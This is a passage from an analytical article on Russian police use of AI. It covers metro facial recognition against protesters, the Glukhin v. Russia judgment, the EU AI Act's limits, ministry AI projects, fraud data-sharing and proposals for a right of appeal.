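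Court records describe how this worked in the metro, where the system is called Sfera ("Sphere"). On 22 August 2022, an operator texted two officers that a woman on the Sfera list for taking part in a rally had entered Novoperedelkino station. The officers asked her to leave the train and took her to a police room. In another case, on 30 September, police detained a man on a platform two minutes after an officer received an alert. His name had gone on the list on 21 September, the day Vladimir Putin announced a partial mobilisation for the war in Ukraine.

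In these cases the software correctly matched a person to the watchlist. Better accuracy would have made the detentions more efficient but no more justified. The objection is to the watchlist, which includes both people wanted for crimes and people who have attended a rally.

### Glukhin v. Russia

The leading judgment on the practice is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (4 July 2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester prosecuted under a law against repeated unauthorised demonstrations. The figure held a banner that began "I'm facing up to five years", as translated in Biometric Update's *ECJ hits Russia with human rights violations due to facial recognition use*.

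Officers of the police anti-extremism centre found a video of the journey on Telegram. They identified Glukhin, collected footage of the trip from metro cameras and detained him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for the administrative (non-criminal) offence of failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object", meaning the cardboard figure.

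The Russian government never expressly admitted using facial recognition. The judges inferred it from how quickly police had identified a stranger in a video, the lack of any other explanation, and public reports of similar cases, including OVD-Info's. Russian law did not require police to record their use of the technology, so Glukhin had no document to produce, and requiring one from him would have protected the police.

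The court unanimously found violations of the rights to private life and to freedom of expression. It accepted that modern identification techniques are important in fighting organised crime and terrorism. But it held that facial recognition is highly intrusive and needs detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, with the highest level of justification for live use. Russian law allowed biometric data to be processed in connection with almost any court proceedings. Glukhin had endangered neither public order nor transport safety, so there was no pressing need to track him. The judges added that using facial recognition in this way could discourage other people from protesting.

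The ruling had little effect in Russia, which had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent organisation, in 2022. The court could still judge events before 16 September that year, but Russia refuses to carry out the court's decisions.

### The authorities' defence

Russian officials say the searches are lawful. In Strasbourg, the government conceded that there had been no warrant out for Glukhin but argued that police were entitled to take "operational-search measures" to find him. Glukhin pointed out that the Russian law on such measures reserves them for criminal offences. Russian courts had rejected that argument, although it relies only on Russian law.

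Moscow's information technology department used another defence in 2019, when the activist Alyona Popova sued over the cameras. It argued that its video was not biometric data because the department did not identify anyone, and the court agreed. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2021) criticises the resulting lack of regulation, oversight and data protection. The separation between the city's footage and the names held by the police is also doubtful in practice. In one of the 2021 protest cases, an anti-extremism officer testified that the department had sent over the footage together with a list of potential protesters.

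By the end of 2022, people detained in the metro had filed 18 lawsuits with OVD-Info's help. The city's transport department refused to explain the legal status of people on the Sfera lists, saying this could reveal how its security technology worked. It is reasonable to keep a camera's technical features secret, but explaining why police put someone on a list would not reveal them. The lower courts still ruled for the authorities in every case that OVD-Info knew of.

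Ovchinsky is not known to have commented on the Glukhin case or on the use of cameras against protesters. His work as an adviser to the interior minister is not evidence that he approves of such use.

### The EU rule on live facial recognition

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(h) of the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. They may also use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third exception lets them look for a suspect in one of the serious crimes the act lists, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

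Even then, a member state must first pass a law allowing such searches. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. They may not use the match alone as the basis for a decision that harms someone.

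The ban does not cover searches of recorded images. Because the act treats these searches as high-risk, the Commission's proposed postponement would delay the duties attached to them, including a bar on untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person. Under the act, Glukhin's cardboard figure would not have justified a live search, and his administrative offence would not have met the condition for searching recordings either.

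In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies. The measure was aimed at Budapest Pride, where participants faced only a fine. Digital rights groups argued that it broke the AI Act. Part of the legal dispute is whether matching a photograph minutes after police take it counts as a live search or one made after the event.

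## His recommendations for the Russian police

Ovchinsky's 2026 columns and the reported parts of his Tsargrad interview contain no recommendations to the Russian police about AI. He comes closest when he praises Kuznetsov's scheme, a plan for running an economy and an army. Any proposals in his four books on technology and crime would date from 2019 or earlier.

Ovchinsky's traceable statements do not show whether he wants the police to link their databases, use only Russian software, set up specialist AI units, seek new laws or accept outside oversight. They also do not show whether he fears the state, companies or foreign powers most.

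The articles Ovchinsky retells don't show whom he mainly fears. Depending on the column, a reader could conclude that it is companies, governments or foreign enemies.

The Interior Ministry and Russian legal scholars have dealt with many of the same questions, but Ovchinsky has not stated a position to compare with theirs.

### The ministry's AI projects

A department head told the state news agency RIA Novosti that Moscow police use AI to find advertisements for drugs on the internet (*МВД Москвы использует ИИ для борьбы с продажей наркотиков в интернете*, "Moscow Police Use AI to Fight Online Drug Sales", 26 June 2026). This is one of the less troubling police uses of AI if an officer reads each advertisement before anyone acts on it, because a wrongly flagged advertisement then wastes only a few minutes of police time.

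A second tool is for precinct officers, who are each responsible for a neighbourhood. Researchers at the Presidential Academy, a state university that trains civil servants, have developed an "AI assistant" to take over some of these officers' routine preparation work, according to RIA Novosti's *В России разработали ИИ-помощника участкового* ("Russia Develops an AI Assistant for Precinct Officers") of 3 September 2026. The academy is not part of the ministry, and the announcement doesn't mean that any police station uses the tool.

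Crime forecasting also has supporters inside the ministry. Kirill Zlokazov and Grant Sarkhoshyan (2025) wrote *Применение искусственного интеллекта для прогнозирования правонарушений и преступлений на транспорте* ("Using AI to Forecast Offences and Crimes on Transport"), whose subtitle mentions theory and methodology. Zlokazov works at the ministry's university in St Petersburg and Sarkhoshyan at its transport police directorate for north-western Russia. Bushuev and Vlasenko (2026), who work at ministry institutes, have written about AI in the traffic police. These articles show what interests ministry researchers, which may be years ahead of what officers use.

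At the St Petersburg International Legal Forum in June 2026, participants in a session on forensic science concluded that their field was turning into a system of forecasting, big-data analysis and threat prevention, as Yevgeny Semyonov (2026) reported in *Выходит в цифру* ("Going Digital") for the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. American and British police have had mixed results with crime forecasts, which is a reason to run trials before introducing such a system.

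### The academy conference of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the ministry's Academy of Management in Moscow held its thirtieth conference on information technology in law enforcement. The academy's head, Lieutenant General Sergei Sinenko, opened it, and Major General Sergei Povolotsky, acting head of the ministry's information technology department, gave a welcoming address. The programme, *Информатизация и информационная безопасность правоохранительных органов* ("Information Technology and Information Security in Law Enforcement"), lists only speakers and titles, so it doesn't show what position either man took on AI.

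Two of the titles suggest some doubt within the ministry. Maxim Tolkachev, deputy head of its cybercrime directorate, spoke on "The Digital Transformation of the Interior Ministry. What For?" Oleg Filimonov of the ministry's research institute, where Ovchinsky once worked, discussed how police officers perceive data-analysis technology. Their perceptions matter in practice because officers may ignore a system they distrust or stop checking the results of one they trust too much.

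The fullest record is of a talk by an outsider, Alexander Zatsarinny (2026), a computer scientist at a research centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Much of his talk, *Научно-практические аспекты внедрения технологий искусственного интеллекта в сфере безопасности* ("Scientific and Practical Aspects of Introducing AI Technologies in Security"), is about war, including drone swarms, electronic jamming and the American military's Maven targeting system. It is evidence of what the ministry's specialists were told, but it isn't ministry policy.

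Zatsarinny names five main obstacles to using AI in security:

- People can't easily explain how a neural network reached its result.
- Attackers can corrupt the training data or the system itself.
- Russia lacks a trusted environment for developing and testing AI.
- Training modern networks takes enormous computing power.
- Qualified specialists are in very short supply.

The first two matter particularly in police work. A suspect can challenge a witness's account by asking what the witness saw, but can't question a similarity score in the same way. Someone who can alter a police system's data could remove a wanted person's face or add an innocent person's.

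### Domestic software

Vladimir Putin has said that Russia should use only its own AI in defence and security, including in its intelligence services. The usual reasons are that a foreign supplier could cut off access, pass data to its own government or build in a hidden weakness. These concerns are reasonable, and German critics of Palantir share some of them.

According to Zatsarinny, Russia currently has no domestic hardware and software for creating AI systems. As a partial solution, his centre proposes dividing the work. Researchers would study all available AI technologies on open computing clusters. Development with restricted data would take place on closed clusters, and final training, testing and operation on further closed systems. This would limit leaks, but the closed systems would still depend on foreign chips and have any flaws already in them.

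Oleg Stepanov and Mikhail Stepanov, legal scholars at a Russian government research institute, are more optimistic. In *Approaches to the Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Application in Law Enforcement* (2025), they write that Russian video-analysis products are often better than foreign ones. Both claims can be true, because a country can write excellent facial recognition software and still depend on imported processors to run it. Reuters reported in 2023 that Moscow's system had used chips from the American companies Nvidia and Intel.

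A bill published on 18 March 2026 would define a "sovereign" AI model as one that Russian citizens have developed and trained in Russia on data collected there. To join a register of trusted models, a model would have to pass quality checks, as well as security checks by the security service (FSB) and the agency for technical and export control. The government softened some provisions after businesses warned that costs could rise by 20–40%. As of June, the law was due to take effect on 1 September 2027.

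According to Zatsarinny's summary, the bill doesn't apply to AI in defence and security. If "security" includes ordinary policing, the new law would regulate a shop's chatbot more closely than a police watchlist, though his own headings treat law and order as a separate field. The EU's AI Act exempts national security but covers the police.

### Specialists

The ministry has had a directorate for crimes involving information technology since 2022. Its first deputy head, Sergei Kalinin, proposed on 24 September 2026 making the use of AI an aggravating circumstance in offences such as slander, illegal access to computer data and the creation of malware, as Nakanune.ru (2026) reported in *МВД хочет строже наказывать за преступления с использованием ИИ* ("Interior Ministry Wants Harsher Punishment for Crimes Using AI"). The proposal would not change how the police themselves use AI.

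The police will find it hard to recruit AI specialists. Zatsarinny cites a 2024 government forecast that Russia would need at least 70,000 of them by 2030. He counts more than 15 leading Russian universities that train them, compared with 36 in China and more than 100 in the United States. The police would have to compete for graduates with companies such as Sber, Yandex and MTS, which help run some of the courses and can recruit directly from them.

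The shortage also affects oversight, because a force without its own specialists has to rely on the supplier to say how often a product errs, and the supplier has an interest in reporting few errors. A small team that can test products on the force's own images would probably be more useful than a large one writing new software.

### Joined databases

The main Russian plans for joining police data with other records concern fraud. *Artificial Intelligence Systems in Combating Economic Crimes* (2026) considers a digital platform on which law enforcement agencies, the Central Bank, commercial banks and telecoms operators would exchange information. The case for it is strong because the evidence of a telephone swindle is spread among them. The phone company has a record of where the call came from, the victim's bank has a record of where the money went, and the recipient's bank has a record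 of who withdrew it. If investigators have to request each record separately, the money is usually gone before they have put the evidence together.

Parts of such an exchange already exist. Since July 2024 Russian banks have had to hold a transfer for two days if the recipient is in the Central Bank's database of fraud cases. If the entry includes police information about a crime, the bank must also suspend the recipient's cards and online banking. A federal law of April 2025 provides for a wider state system to share data on fraud.

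These rules do not depend on AI, but they show what can happen when one agency's record triggers another's action. The bank that blocks the card has not investigated the case and can't tell whether the police entry is right. Someone whose account a fraudster used without permission may be cut off from their wages. A person can apply to the Central Bank to be removed from the database, but removal is slower than blocking. AI would make appeals more important because it could add many more names based on patterns that nobody has explained to those people.

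### The right to appeal

Stepanov and Stepanov are mainly concerned about the lack of such remedies. They argue that the soundness of AI's conclusions depends on the competence of the people who design and train it, so citizens need additional guarantees in case those people make a mistake. They want Russia to create a legal mechanism for appealing decisions that officials base on AI's recommendations or that AI makes directly.

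The comparison that leads them to this conclusion is less convincing. They describe an "Eastern" approach, in which China puts society's interests above the individual's and rates citizens' trustworthiness, and a "Western" one, in which states watch people just as closely but don't tell them. They acknowledge that China has never fully introduced its social credit system and that it consists of dozens of local pilot schemes. They also credit AI cameras with a 42.7% fall in eight kinds of serious crime in China from 2012 to 2016, but that figure comes from a Chinese state newspaper and includes no comparison with areas without the cameras. They report some decline in extremism in Xinjiang but do not mention the detention camps there.

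Their account of the West fits the secret programmes that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, but not London's police, who publish their facial recognition results, or the EU, whose rules on police AI are public. The most serious charge is that the United States puts "unreliable" people in secret prisons without trial and tortures them. The two works cited in support are about Guantanamo and psychologists' role in torture. Those abuses were real, but they are not evidence of what happens to people whom police software flags.

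Stepanov and Stepanov place Russia closer to the West, which is odd because they say the Western approach lacks published rules. Their account of Russia is based on published rules, chiefly a 2016 law that makes telecoms operators keep the content of calls and messages for up to six months and records of them for three years. They also note that the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2015 that Russia's system for intercepting communications violated the right to private life.

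The proposal for a right of appeal doesn't depend on any of this. Russians can already challenge an investigator's decision in court and appeal against a fine, but they lack a way to contest the software's part in the decision. To do so, a person would at least need to know that police had used AI, see the result and the data behind it, and have someone with the power to overturn the decision examine both. The Glukhin case showed why the first condition matters, since police had no duty to record a facial recognition search. Stepanov and Stepanov leave these details to future legislation.

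### Decisions that stay with a person

Ivan Solovyov, a prominent Russian lawyer, thinks AI could organise forensic data, analyse information about suspects and handle traffic fines based on reliable recordings, Maria Medvedeva (2026) reported on 26 October in *«Мог бы применяться»* ("Could Be Used") for the television channel Pyaty Kanal. He considers it completely unsuitable where something has to be proved, and he would also leave detective work, investigative procedures and interrogations to people.

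Traffic fines are a good test of it, because Russia already issues them in huge numbers. Stepanov and Stepanov count 220.9 million camera-based penalties in 2023, worth about 140.9 billion roubles, or roughly 640 roubles each. If only one in 10,000 were wrong, about 22,000 fines a year would be mistaken, and many drivers would pay because an appeal would take more time than the fine is worth. A case may also look uncontested only because the driver hasn't yet seen the photograph. In 2016 Moscow's traffic police had to cancel a fine issued to a driver whose car's shadow had crossed a solid line.

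Solovyov also suggests that AI could generate an offender's likely personality and appearance and predict what the offender will do next. His division does not hold here, because investigators would use these guesses long before anyone contested them in court. A generated face can look as convincing as a photograph, and a witness who sees it may later remember it instead of the offender's real face.

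Russian law already reserves some decisions for people. The personal data law generally forbids decisions with legal consequences that are based solely on automated processing, unless the person consents in writing or a federal law allows it. The Code of Criminal Procedure requires judges, prosecutors and investigators to weigh evidence by their own inner conviction, and says that no evidence has a predetermined force. A 99% similarity score therefore can't prove guilt by itself. Neither rule gives much protection to someone stopped on a metro platform because of an alert, because the officer has formally made the decision.

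Igor Krasnov, the chairman of the Supreme Court, has announced that a plan for introducing AI into judicial work has been approved. The plan includes principles for protecting human rights. He has also called for judges to be trained in handling digital evidence, which could affect the police if judges begin to ask how an investigator's software found the suspect.
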